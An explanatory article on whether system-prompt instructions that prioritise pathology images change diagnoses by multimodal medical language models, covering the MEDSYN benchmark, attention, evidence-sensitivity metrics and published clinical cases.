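# Telling a medical AI model to put one kind of input first: does it change the diagnosis?

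## What does it mean to tell a medical model which input to trust?

Multimodal medical models are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. A doctor or researcher can give one a patient's history, a scan and a pathology image (a photograph of tissue or cells under the microscope), and ask for a diagnosis. Each form of input is called a modality, a word that in medicine also covers kinds of investigation, such as CT or microscopy. These models often weigh their inputs badly. One simple remedy is a priority instruction, a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to give one input more weight than the others. In *MEDSYN*, a benchmark of 452 complex published cases, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried an instruction that puts pathology images first.

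*Large Lung Consolidation* (Marc, Pescaru and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Timișoara, Romania, that shows why someone would want such a rule. A 72-year-old woman who had never smoked came in with a cough, breathlessness and fatigue, and had lost about 3 kg in a month. Her CT scan showed a mass in the right lung, wrapped around the start of an airway, with enlarged lymph nodes nearby. It looked like cancer. But a biopsy showed granulomas, compact clusters of immune cells, which pointed to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease of unknown cause. Because the biopsy didn't match the scan, the doctors took a second one, which again showed granulomas and no sign of cancer. Three months into steroid treatment, the mass had shrunk markedly.

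Suppose an examiner turns this case into a question for a model, with the history as text, the CT scan and first biopsy as images, and four possible answers: lung cancer, sarcoidosis, tuberculosis and fungal infection. The last two are included because they also produce granulomas, and Marc and colleagues point out that doctors cannot distinguish sarcoidosis from other granulomatous diseases by the tissue alone. The examiner also uses a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the user's message and apply to the whole exchange, to tell the model that pathology images come first.

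The four options are a short differential diagnosis, a set of conditions that could plausibly explain the findings so far. The final diagnosis is the one condition that the doctor or model settles on after weighing all the evidence. Listing possible conditions and choosing among them are different skills, and Chen and colleagues test them separately. Researchers usually score the choice by accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the model picks the correct option. Guessing among four options gives about 25%. Researchers state differences in accuracy in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 42% is two percentage points, although it is a 5% relative increase. On a test of 400 cases, one percentage point is four cases.

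### From images and words to one sequence

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Images have to be converted to the same form before the model can use them. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is a convenient example. Chen and colleagues tested their pathology-first prompt on its 7-billion-parameter version and on two medical models built from that version, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision.

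Qwen2.5-VL first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*). A vision encoder, a neural network separate from the language model, turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is there. A smaller network then converts each group of four neighbouring patches into a single token of the same length as a text token (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version).

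If the biopsy photograph is 896 pixels square, it yields 4,096 patches and therefore 1,024 tokens. The number of tokens depends heavily on the model's design. The newer Qwen3-VL turns an image of that size into 784 tokens, according to *VTCBench* (2025), and Google's Gemma 3 turns it into 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Commercial models work similarly. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, its models use one token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 1,296 tokens.

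The tokens may still lose detail that a pathologist would see. Large images may be shrunk before the model processes them, and four patches become one token whether they show blank background or the edge of a granuloma. Anthropic warns that its models are not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs, and OpenAI says its models are unsuitable for specialised medical images.

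The image tokens are then placed among the text tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". Special tokens mark where an image begins and ends, as *Qwen2-VL* (2024) describes for the previous generation. For the woman in Timișoara, the model receives one long sequence containing the system prompt, the history, about a thousand tokens of CT scan, about a thousand of biopsy, and the question with its four options.

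Some models do not place image tokens in the text sequence. *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026) describes an older system, BLIP, that instead brings the image in through extra layers inside the text network. The single sequence is the usual arrangement, though, and the one that matters for the models in the pathology-first test.

### What attention does

Attention is the operation that lets information pass between the tokens. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, write the score of token *j* for token *i* as

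$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the length of the lists. A function known as softmax converts the scores into weights, all positive and adding up to one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}$$

Token *i* then receives the values of the other tokens, mixed in those proportions.

In an invented example with only two sources, a biopsy token that scores 2 and a patient-history token that scores 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The operation treats tokens the same way whether they began as pixels or as words. It also runs many times. Qwen2.5-VL's 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers, each with multiple attention units, or heads, and each head produces its own weights for every token. So no single number in the model is "the weight of the biopsy". A head in one layer may draw mostly on the biopsy while another draws mostly on the history, and adding up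 their weights would not settle how much either input mattered to the diagnosis.

At the end of the sequence, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the prompt asks for a letter from A to D, the probabilities of those four letters are in effect the model's probabilities for the diagnoses, perhaps 0.45 for cancer, 0.35 for sarcoidosis and the rest for the two infections. The answer is usually the most probable letter. If the model writes an explanation first, it also generates that one token at a time, and each token is added to the sequence and can affect later ones.

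### Where the instruction sits

The system prompt enters this process as more text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the software that many open models use, explains that the model receives a chat's list of messages as a sequence of tokens, with markers showing which parts are the system prompt, the user's messages and the replies. The system prompt usually comes first. Models follow it because developers have trained them to follow instructions on many conversations in that format.

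In a model of this kind, a token can take in information only from itself and the tokens before it. Because the words "pathology images come first" precede the image tokens and the answer, they can affect how the model processes both. But the model encodes the instruction before it reaches the biopsy, so the encoding is the same whether the tissue photograph is sharp and decisive or too blurred to use. Any adjustment for image quality has to happen later in the sequence.

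The other consequence is that the system prompt cannot change what the vision encoder produces. In the Qwen design, the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with any text, so it produces the same description of the biopsy under every system prompt. An instruction to "examine the image carefully" does not make the encoder process the image again in more detail. If the encoder's description leaves out the giant cells in the tissue, rewording the prompt cannot add them. The prompt can only change how the language model uses that description.

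Pan and colleagues built a numerical control for how strongly a model favours one modality, which works on models whose internals they can access. In selected attention heads, they add a number to the scores of all tokens from the favoured modality and subtract it from the scores of the competing modality. In the two-token example above, adding 1 to the biopsy score and subtracting 1 from the history score moves the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.95 and 0.05. A larger number moves them further. A prompt has no such setting. Writing "primary weight" in capitals adds a few tokens to a sequence of several thousand, and whether those tokens shift the attention scores, by how much and in which heads, depends on what the model learned in training. The author of the prompt would have to test the model to find out whether "primary" and "some" have different effects.

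Developers speak of system prompts as having authority, which may suggest something stronger. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, assigns every instruction an authority level to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That ranking applies to instructions, not to evidence such as the CT scan and the biopsy. A model could treat the pathology-first instruction as fully authoritative and still have no reliable way to change how much weight it gives each image.

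### Answer, influence and written reasoning

After someone adds a priority instruction, the model's output can change in any of three places. The most visible is the answer, which is the only one that affects accuracy. For example, the model might switch its diagnosis from lung cancer to sarcoidosis.

An input's influence is how much it contributes to the answer. The natural way to measure it is to remove the input and see how much the probabilities change. The table shows invented probabilities of sarcoidosis for the Timișoara case, with and without the biopsy image.

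| System prompt | All inputs | Biopsy image removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority instruction | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Pathology first, outcome A | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pathology first, outcome B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

With all inputs present, the model answers "sarcoidosis" under every prompt, so its accuracy is the same throughout. In outcome A, the instruction triples the biopsy's influence, as it was meant to do. In outcome B, the probability of sarcoidosis rises by just as much, but it also rises when the biopsy is left out. The extra words changed the probabilities in some other way, perhaps because a prompt that mentions pathology repeatedly makes certain diagnoses more likely whatever the picture shows. Someone who looked only at the first column of figures would conclude that the instruction had worked equally well in both outcomes.

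A pathology-first instruction can also affect the reasoning that the model writes down. The model can easily produce an explanation that begins with the granulomas in the biopsy and mentions the CT scan afterwards, even if the biopsy did not determine its answer. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A model can write fluently about the tissue when its choice rests on the patient's age and weight loss, or write mostly about the history when the biopsy decided the answer. MEDSYN's multiple-choice accuracy does not measure the quality of explanations.

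Suppose all three do change, and the model now answers from the biopsy and explains that it did so. That would be an improvement for the woman in Timișoara, because her biopsy was right and her scan was misleading. The 2026 *Case Report* on a CT-guided biopsy of a mass in the chest describes a man for whom the same rule would have favored the wrong result. His PET-CT scan strongly suggested cancer, but two biopsies through the airway came back negative before a third, by a different route, showed that he did have cancer. Marc and colleagues mention a 68-year-old man whose lymph nodes contained genuine granulomas and who was treated for sarcoidosis; a later biopsy found lung cancer.

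Overall accuracy hides such reversals because it shows only the net change. If an instruction raises accuracy by one percentage point on 400 cases, it may have corrected four answers and spoiled none, or corrected 24 and spoiled 20. The doctors in Timișoara put off the choice and took another sample when their evidence conflicted, which the multiple-choice format also rules out.

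## Do these models lean on text at the expense of images?

The argument for a pathology-first prompt starts from a suspicion that models give too much weight to text and too little to images. Some of the most direct evidence comes from MEDSYN, in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of each case and measured the change in accuracy. Other researchers have instead removed the image or paired it with a misleading history. Most of these tests suggest that text influences the answer more than images do. The reason is harder to establish. A model may neglect an image it can read, which a prompt might correct, or it may be unable to read the image.

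MEDSYN's cases are hard. Chen and colleagues collected them from case reports published between November 2015 and October 2025 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Records series and the *National Medical Journal of China*. They excluded cases with an uninterpretable image and cases whose evidence did not settle the diagnosis. Of the 452 that remained, 398 are in English and 54 in Chinese. The average case has 8.42 images of about four different kinds, such as CT, MRI, microscopy and photographs of the patient. Laboratory results are also presented as images, cropped from the journals' printed tables. The text consists of the medical history and physical examination findings.

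The 18 models listed plausible diagnoses and chose the final diagnosis from four options. Two senior physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, did the same for the English cases and agreed on a joint answer to each. The best models did better than the physicians at listing diagnoses. GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in 88.55% of its lists, compared with 77.13% for the physicians. But the physicians chose the correct final diagnosis in 72.11% of cases, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 64.57%, or 30 fewer cases. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 33.92%, about nine points better than guessing.

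The physicians scored five points lower when choosing a diagnosis than when listing possible ones, while the models scored about 20 points lower on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can think of the right diagnosis but are poor at combining evidence to settle on it. The two scores are not quite comparable, since one measures whether a free list includes the right diagnosis and the other measures whether it is chosen over three close alternatives. Still, the physicians did the same two tasks and their score fell much less.

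### Taking the history away

To measure the text's effect, Chen and colleagues reran the final-diagnosis test on the English cases with three small models, once with the history and examination findings deleted and once with them replaced by random text of the same length. In a separate experiment, they kept the history and replaced the images with experts' written findings. The table gives accuracy in each condition, with the change in percentage points.

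| Model | Full case | History removed | Random text instead of history | Written findings instead of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.69% | 42.21% (+3.52) | 39.70% (+1.01) | 52.26% (+13.57) |
| Lingshu | 36.93% | 43.97% (+7.04) | 41.71% (+4.78) | 54.27% (+17.34) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 33.92% | 34.42% (+0.50) | 34.67% (+0.75) | 50.50% (+16.58) |

All three models did better without the history, by 28 cases for Lingshu, 14 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and two for Qwen2.5-VL. A history should have helped, or at worst made no difference.

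Replacing the history with random text controls for input length. Deleting the history also shortens the input, and a model might do better simply because it has fewer tokens to handle. Random text removes the meaning but keeps the length the same. With random text, Lingshu kept about two-thirds of its gain from deleting the history, so most of the harm to that model seems to have come from the history's content. HuatuoGPT-Vision kept less than a third, so either input length mattered more for that model or the random text did some harm of its own.

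Some of this could be noise, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose removing the history changed 100 of a model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. Lingshu's gain of 28 would then mean that 64 answers became right and 36 became wrong, which would rarely happen by chance. The split for HuatuoGPT-Vision would be 57 to 43, which would happen by chance fairly often. A difference of two cases for Qwen2.5-VL is no evidence either way.

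The three models are also closely related, since Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both built on Qwen2.5-VL. The effect is clear in Lingshu, plausible in HuatuoGPT-Vision and absent from Qwen2.5-VL. Perhaps medical training made those first two models more responsive to a patient's history, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in Lingshu, the average text token received much more attention than the average image token, and that the gap narrowed when random text replaced the history. This fits their explanation that coherent clinical text draws the model's attention away from the images, although attention weights alone cannot show what determined an answer.

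The models could do without the history for a more innocent reason. Chen and colleagues chose wrong options that were plausible for the patient, so the history does little to separate the four answers. On other tests, text helps. *MedReaMM* (2026), a benchmark that combines medical records, images and captions, reports that every model did worse when any one of the three was missing. In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, which covers 138 internal medicine cases with one image each, a brief history improved the accuracy of all three models. A history can evidently help or distract, depending on the alternatives the model has to rule out.

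### Taking the image away

The reverse experiment removes the image and keeps the text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones. They seldom pointed out that the images were missing. In a related test, more than 60% of the time, frontier models confidently described images they had not been given.

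A model that can answer many questions without an image may still use the image whenever it has one. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, leaving out the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. With no images to use, it had learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

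How much a model loses without images also depends on the type of question. *PathoJev* (2026) introduces a model for pathology images and tests it on eight benchmarks with and without the pictures. On seven of them, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 6.7 to 35.5 points lower without images. The exception was a set of 90 questions that each describe a patient in words, where it scored 25.6% with images and 28.9% without. That difference is only three questions, so it doesn't show that the images did harm, but they didn't improve the score either. Of the eight benchmarks, this set most resembles MEDSYN's cases.

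A written report on the scan can make the image almost redundant. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model answered yes-or-no questions about chest findings with 93.1% accuracy when it had both the image and the report. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the image and by 15.8 points without the report. Trusting a report by someone who has already examined the scan is reasonable, but the model did worryingly badly with the image alone. It scored 77.3%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 84.6%.

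Doctors' gains from images are hard to compare with models' gains when the doctors start from lower accuracy. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, Agbareia, Omar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three primary care physicians short cases with and without a picture. On the main set of 100 cases, the picture raised the physicians' accuracy from 42.3% to 70.7%, GPT-4o's from 75% to 89% and Claude's from 64% to 77%. The researchers take the physicians' larger gain as a sign that models extract less from images. But GPT-4o gained 14 of a possible 25 points, a slightly larger share than the physicians did. The smaller set of 20 cases is more troubling for Claude, whose accuracy fell from 55% to 35% with the image, though that is a difference of only four cases.

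Results for newer models are also mixed. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* reports that removing the images from 200 quiz cases made no statistically significant difference to the performance of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is striking because the quiz is about images.

### Unread or unused?

A model that gets little from an image may be unable to interpret it, or may interpret it correctly and then give it too little weight. To find out which applies to the woman in Timișoara, an examiner could show the model her biopsy alone and ask what is in it. If the model describes granulomas, but diagnoses lung cancer once it also has her weight loss and CT scan, it can read the biopsy but gives it too little weight. If it can't find the granulomas even in the biopsy alone, an instruction to prioritise the biopsy would give more weight to a bad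 reading.

MEDSYN's written-findings experiment does not separate these two faults. It kept the patient history the same and replaced the images from investigations with written findings. The three small models' scores rose by between 13.57 and 17.34 points. OpenAI's o3 rose from 64.07% to 75.38% and GPT-5.2 from 60.45% to 75.13%, both above the physicians' score, although the physicians had worked from the images. An expert's written findings would help a model that cannot read a CT scan, but they would also help one that can read the scan and prefers text.

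Written findings also reflect an expert's decision about which features are worth mentioning. GPT-5 compiled the summaries from the published discussions and captions, and was instructed to include an interpretation where the source stated one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the experts' judgement, which a better vision encoder would not supply.

Even so, giving the small models written findings helped them far more than removing the history did. Qwen2.5-VL gained 16.58 points from the findings and 0.50 from removing the history. If the main problem were that the history distracted the model from images it could read well, removing it should have recovered much more of that gain.

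Hussain, Masood and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, ran the kind of control that MEDSYN lacks. They trained a classifier to detect 14 findings from chest X-rays and radiology reports, and scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a finding above a random case without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The classifier reached 0.9957 with both inputs and 0.9955 with the report alone, but only 0.5804 with the X-ray alone. The researchers then trained a separate model only on the X-rays, which reached 0.7896. The X-rays therefore contained useful information, but the first classifier had mostly failed to learn it because the answer was easier to get from the reports.

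The example is extreme, since a radiology report often names the finding that the classifier has to detect, and this was a purpose-built classifier, not a language model that follows instructions. Still, it shows that the two faults can have a common origin. A model that can rely on text during training may neglect the images and still be unable to read them well when someone later prompts it. Hussain and colleagues raised the X-ray score to 0.7697 with training changes that included sometimes hiding one of the inputs.

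There is plenty of evidence that general-purpose models read medical images poorly. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, recognised the type of scan and the part of the body almost perfectly but were much less reliable at detecting and locating lesions. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two photographs of each of 200 biopsied skin lesions. With six possible diagnoses, they were right on 84 and 85 lesions. An image classifier from 2015, which Lynch had fine-tuned on skin images for about twenty minutes, was right on 125. The photographs therefore contained information that the two larger models missed, and a distracting case history does not obviously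 explain why.

### When the history misleads

A stronger test of whether models neglect images is to make the text point to the wrong answer. In *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,090 cases. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% to 28% when the vignette, the short written description of the patient, was misleading. This 56-point drop is far larger than any change in MEDSYN's text-removal test, but the two tests measure different things, because a history that supports a particular wrong diagnosis is harder to overcome than one that merely fails to help.

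Two small clinical studies from 2026 describe such errors. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about low back pain. The researchers judged 88.4% of the models' written recommendations to be accurate. They then added five imaging cases. In three, the models had to read CT or MRI slices, and they averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other two, the history conflicted with the imaging, and the models averaged 3.35 out of 5.

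Zhang and colleagues argue that the higher score came from the text. In one of the two cases, ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine), the models were given a positive result for HLA-B27, a genetic marker associated with the disease. They usually identified the main disease but missed secondary problems that were visible only on the scans. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the study didn't run the cases without the laboratory result or without the images, so it can't confirm where the answers came from. Responses lost marks for both missed diagnoses and inappropriate treatment advice, so a score of 4 does not necessarily mean that the model overlooked something on the scan. Two cases are also too few to show how often this happens.

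Shi and Tong (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 42 patients with bone tumours or similar lesions. They photographed the scans from a monitor with a handheld phone, including the glare, to imitate remote consultations in China. One system prompt gave the model the role of a radiologist, and the other gave it the role of an orthopaedic cancer specialist. They ran each prompt with and without access to reference texts. Without reference texts, the model's first diagnosis was right for 12 patients under the radiologist prompt and 8 under the specialist prompt.

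One patient, a 15-year-old boy, had injured his leg the day before. He had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and the MRI showed a mass almost 13 cm long. Under the radiologist prompt, the model diagnosed an injury to the growth plate, and with the reference texts available it described the mass as swelling and bleeding. The boy did have a fracture, but the cancer had caused it. Under the specialist prompt, the model kept a bone tumour among its possible diagnoses. For a 47-year-old woman with a harmless bone cyst, the model listed cancer that had spread from elsewhere first, apparently because of her age. It also described ragged margins that the scans did not show.

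In these cases the written description of the image changes to fit the history. This is more worrying than a wrong answer alone, because a doctor reading the model's output would find visual evidence cited for the wrong diagnosis. The boy's case also suggests that a system prompt may change how closely a model follows the history. However, the specialist prompt did worse overall on first diagnoses, and a prompt about cancer might just make cancer a more likely answer.

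Adding more text did not help. With the reference texts, the number of patients whose first diagnosis was correct under the radiologist prompt fell from 12 to six, as seven correct answers became wrong and one wrong answer became correct. Shi and Tong report a p-value of 0.03, but an exact test is more appropriate with only eight changed answers. It gives 0.07, so the decline may be due to chance.

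The study's biggest gap is that Shi and Tong never ran the same cases with clean images. When a photograph is full of glare, it is sensible to rely on the patient's age and history, and a human consultant might do the same. Shi and Tong also selected the slices themselves and never ran the cases without the history. The study documents striking errors, but it can't show whether the model ignored good images or relied on the text because the images were poor.

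### The newest models

Most of this evidence comes from models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, comes closest to an image-removal test on a current model. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.4% of cases with images and text and 22.4% with text alone. That one-point difference shows very little, because many of the cases have no images in either condition, and the text-only version leaves out 39 cases that depend on a picture. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tests whether GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 miss abnormalities in synthetic clinical photographs or report ones that aren't there. Like Lynch's skin test, it mainly tests how well models read images.

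Nobody appears to have repeated MEDSYN's text-removal experiment on any of these models. Chen and colleagues did not run it on their strongest models either, and included o3 and GPT-5.2 only in the written-findings comparison. The finding that a patient's history distracts a model from better evidence in the images therefore rests on two 7-billion-parameter medical models, and it is unclear whether it holds for the systems doctors and patients now use.

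## How can one measure the weight a model gives to each input?

To find out how much a patient's history mattered, Chen and colleagues compared how many cases each model got right with and without it. This comparison is easy to understand, but it misses a good deal of an input's influence. Suppose that removing a biopsy image lowers the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still gives the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Parcalabescu and Frank point out in *MM-SHAP* (2022) that accuracy also stays the same when the model is wrong both with and without the image, even if it relied on a misreading of the image.

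The answers an input corrects and the answers it makes wrong can also cancel out in a model's overall accuracy. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts the two separately by comparing each answer with and without the images. Across 20 models, 58.2% of answers on the physicians' exam were right with or without the images, and another 10.7% were right only with them. On each profession's exam, the images turned at most 8.5% of answers from right to wrong.

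The result also depends on whether the researcher removes an input or replaces it with another patient's. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes some tests that removed the X-ray or the history, and others that paired the X-ray with the history of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. In every model, changing the text reduced performance far more than changing the image. But a swap adds evidence for the wrong diagnosis, which removal does not, so a drop in accuracy after a swap partly measures how easily the model is misled.

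### Evidence Sensitivity

To catch changes that leave the answer the same, Chen and colleagues measure how far the model's probabilities move. They call this Evidence Sensitivity:

$$S^{(m)} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(y \mid \mathcal{E}) \,\|\, p(y \mid \mathcal{E} \setminus \{e_m\})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is all the evidence in a case, $e_m$ is one type of evidence, such as microscopy, and $y$ stands for the possible answers. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it for two sets $P$ and $Q$, one takes their average, $M$, and measures how far each set lies from it:

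$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

Take the woman in Timișoara again, with invented figures. With the biopsy image, the model gives sarcoidosis 0.5, lung cancer 0.3, and tuberculosis and fungal infection 0.1 each. Without it, sarcoidosis falls to 0.3 and lung cancer rises to 0.5. The averages are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The two infections contribute nothing because their probabilities didn't change, and the two halves of the formula happen to be equal, so

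$$S = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.112 - 0.086 \approx 0.025$$

The value is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, when removing the image changes nothing, to about 0.693, when the model is certain of one answer with the image and certain of a different one without it.

S is only 0.025 even though the diagnosis reverses, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in probability. If removing the biopsy had moved half as much probability from sarcoidosis to lung cancer (0.45 and 0.35 becoming 0.35 and 0.45), S would have been about 0.006, a quarter as large. A larger S does not necessarily mean that the answer changed. If sarcoidosis fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and the other three diagnoses shared the rest equally, S would be 0.032, but the model would still choose sarcoidosis.

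The most important limitation of S is that it doesn't show whether the biopsy image moved the model towards the right diagnosis or away from it. If the two sets of probabilities changed places, so that the model favoured lung cancer with the image and sarcoidosis without it, S would still be 0.025. A researcher who knows the right diagnosis can recover the direction by also recording whether its probability rose or fell.

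A low S does not prove that the model ignored the evidence, either. The doctors in Timișoara took two biopsies, and both showed granulomas. A model might rely heavily on those granulomas and still barely change its answer when one of the two photographs is removed. Chen and colleagues remove all the evidence of one type together, which solves this problem for duplicate biopsies but not for a scan and a biopsy that point to the same disease.

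Information from an image can also reach the answer indirectly. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked chosen tokens from attending to the image while keeping everything the model had already computed. They mainly tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, on tasks such as counting coloured objects. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer tokens didn't measurably lower its accuracy, as long as the question tokens had had access to the image. When it reasoned step by step, the same block did lower its accuracy. Supplying the needed colours in text made the model robust to the block. Osaka and colleagues therefore warn that zero loss of accuracy doesn't show that the model didn't use the image.

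### The cross-modal gap

Evidence Sensitivity has no ideal value, because a blurred biopsy should move the probabilities less than a sharp one. For a point of comparison, Chen and colleagues calculate S twice, once for the image and once for a written summary of what experts found in it. If the model used both equally well, the two values would be about the same. The cross-modal gap is the difference between them, which the researchers summarise across cases as a normalised mean squared error:

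$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (S_{\text{image},i} - S_{\text{text},i})^2}{\sum_i S_{\text{text},i}^2}$$

where *i* stands for each case. An NMSE of 0 means that the image and the text moved the probabilities equally far in every case. For a model that completely ignores images, S_image is always 0. The top and bottom of the fraction are then the same, and the NMSE is exactly 1.

That makes 1 a useful mark for reading MEDSYN's values, which come from the three small models before any change to the prompt:

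| Evidence type | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Lingshu | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Clinical photographs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| MRI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory results | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| X-ray | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The averages are barely better than the score of a model that ignores every image, but images did affect the three models in some cases. Chen and colleagues plotted the two sensitivities against each other and found that the points formed an L. In many cases the text affected the model and the image hardly did, while in others the reverse was true. An NMSE above 1, such as the one for laboratory results, requires the image to have affected the model much more than the text in at least some cases.

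Chen and colleagues report that models with a lower average NMSE are more accurate. The three models follow that order, but three unrelated models would do so by chance one time in six, and these three are closely related. HuatuoGPT-Vision, the most accurate model, had the highest microscopy NMSE, so the microscopy values don't follow the order.

Two results for microscopy seem to contradict each other. In over 70% of cases (77.6% for HuatuoGPT-Vision), the microscopy image influenced the model less than the written findings did. Chen and colleagues call this a systematic undersensitivity to microscopy images, and they wrote a pathology-first prompt because of it. Yet microscopy had the lowest NMSE of the six evidence types in all three models.

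Both can be true because the percentage counts only which value was larger, while the NMSE compares the size of the differences with how strongly the text moved the model. An invented example with four cases of each type shows how this works:

| Evidence type | S from text | S from image | Image lower | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
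| X-ray | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |

Image and text differ by 0.1 in all eight cases. The microscopy NMSE is lower only because written pathology findings change the model's output more, which increases the denominator. Something similar may have happened in MEDSYN, since a written biopsy finding often comes close to naming the disease. The choice of microscopy for the prompt is based on the direction of the differences. Choosing the evidence type with the largest NMSE would have led to a prompt about X-rays or laboratory results.

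The NMSE has the weaknesses of S and some of its own. It squares values that already grow with the square of the shift, so a case in which the probabilities move twice as far counts roughly sixteen times as much. A few cases with large shifts can therefore dominate the result. The comparison also assumes that the image and text contain the same evidence, although the text includes some of the experts' interpretation. A model may be weighing both correctly even if it responds less to the photograph than to "granulomas consistent with sarcoidosis".

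The NMSE can be low even when the model completely misreads an input. Suppose that without any biopsy evidence the model gives sarcoidosis and lung cancer 0.4 each. Adding the written findings changes these to 0.6 and 0.2, while adding the photograph instead changes them to 0.2 and 0.6. The two sensitivities are identical, so this case adds nothing to the gap, even though the photograph led the model to lung cancer, the wrong disease. Chen and colleagues report that their prompt slightly lowered the microscopy NMSE, but that figure alone cannot rule out such misreadings.

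### Attention

For open models, researchers can also look at the attention weights. Chen and colleagues use Relative Attention per Token (RAPT), a measure from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*. In a given layer, for a group of tokens $G$ such as the biopsy image, it is

$$\mathrm{RAPT}_G = \Big(\sum_{i \in G} a_i\Big) \times \frac{N}{N_G}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that token *i* receives, averaged over the layer's heads, $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole input and $N_G$ is the number in the group. A value of 1 means that the group's tokens receive the average amount. If an input has 3,000 tokens, and the biopsy's 1,000 tokens receive 20% of the attention, their RAPT is 0.6. A history of 300 tokens that receives 30% has a RAPT of 3. Per token, the history gets five times as much attention, but its total share is only one and a half times as large.

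This makes the measure sensitive to image size. If the examiner uploads a larger photograph that takes up 4,000 tokens and still receives 20% of the attention, its RAPT halves to 0.3. *When Language Overrules* (2025) reports a similar experiment with audio, time series and graph data. Repeating the non-text tokens up to ten times, with no new information, raised a per-token index of text dominance in all three models tested. In one model, the index shifted from graph dominance to text dominance. In a video model, each text token received far more attention than each video token, but the video tokens together received 50.9% of the total.

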